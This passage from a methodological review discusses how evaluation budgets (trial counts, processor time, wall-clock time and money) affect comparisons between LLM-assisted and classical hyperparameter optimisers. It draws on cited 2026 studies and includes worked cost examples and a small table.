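Counting evaluations makes sense when each one takes a lot of resources, but the evaluator still has to define what counts as one. Successive halving, another classical method in the adviser study, first tests many configurations on few rows. Rodrigues and colleagues left it out of their evaluation-by-evaluation comparison because these partial tests don't count as full evaluations. The definition also has to cover invalid proposals. The adviser's program rejects settings outside the permitted ranges before training, so an invalid proposal uses an LLM call but no evaluation.

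Crashes can matter much less when the budget is set in hours than when it is set in trials. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, 24 hours is enough for 288 full trials. One method based on a small language model made 668 because 64 percent of them ran out of memory and stopped early, and about 240 finished. With a budget of 288 trials, the same crash rate would have left only about 104.

Evaluation budgets can also leave out work done before the official start. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) studies language models that suggest starting points for tuning software. It gives every method 24 evaluations, including those used for early scouting. It separately lists the 6 to 48 benchmark accesses used to prepare a reusable set of rules. Listing them separately is sensible when many later runs will share the rules, but a user with only one table would have to count them all. The hand-chosen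 default in the adviser study is the same kind of prior knowledge, and using it did not count against classical search's budget.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal processor time. In the study by Sergazinov and colleagues, the typical time to fit a model in the enlarged space was 0.9 to 2.4 times the time in the original space, depending on the model type. If processor time had been fixed instead, some of the enlarged spaces would have received fewer than half as many trials as the originals. A processor-time limit still doesn't cover the language model. In the flight study, for example, the CPU limit excluded the hosted model.

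Wall-clock time includes the wait for the language model, and on small tables the wait can dominate. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) reports average times for a hybrid method on 104 datasets. Each iteration took 13.78 seconds for the language model, 2.56 for the classical optimiser and 63.02 to train and validate the proposed model. The second row below keeps the first two times and supposes that training takes one second:

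| Training time per evaluation | Evaluations in an hour, hybrid | Evaluations in an hour, classical part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 63 seconds | 45 | 55 |
| 1 second | 210 | 1,010 |

When training is slow, the time spent running the language model reduces the hybrid's evaluations by about a sixth. Better proposals can make up for that, and the hybrid was twice as fast as the next-best method in wall-clock time. If training took one second, the hybrid would complete only a fifth as many evaluations as the classical optimiser in the same time. A comparison at equal numbers of evaluations would not show this difference.

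When evaluations are this cheap, it makes sense to get more out of each proposal. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) writes the cost of a search with K proposals as

K · (c_llm + B · c_ev),

where c_llm is the cost of one proposal, c_ev the cost of one evaluation, and B the number of evaluations a classical optimiser spends tuning each proposal. If a proposal takes minutes and an evaluation takes seconds or less, 100 evaluations per proposal might add only 10 to 100 percent to the total. When each evaluation is a long training run, the balance reverses.

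The clock also has to start at the same point for every method. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) starts it before a method screens its candidates and decides where to search, and counts only evaluations that finish before the shared deadline. As with TML-bench, the effect of a time limit can still be hard to interpret if the instructions change along with the limit.

A budget in money lets a method divide its resources between thinking and testing. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) gives coding agents $5, $10 or $25 to improve another agent and lets them choose when to run evaluations. The same rule would have greatly changed the code-editing comparison on tables. If a trial takes one minute on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, the roughly $35 that an agent run cost would pay for 1,050 classical trials beyond the 50 that TPE had. On a small table, many of these extra trials might raise only the validation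 score.

The winner can depend on the size of the budget, whatever unit it is measured in. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026) compares optimisers on software engineering tasks and finds that, on half of the tasks, the best one at 30 evaluations is no longer the best at 200. In the adviser study, the language model Haiku is slightly ahead of random search with the default at two evaluations but behind it at twelve.
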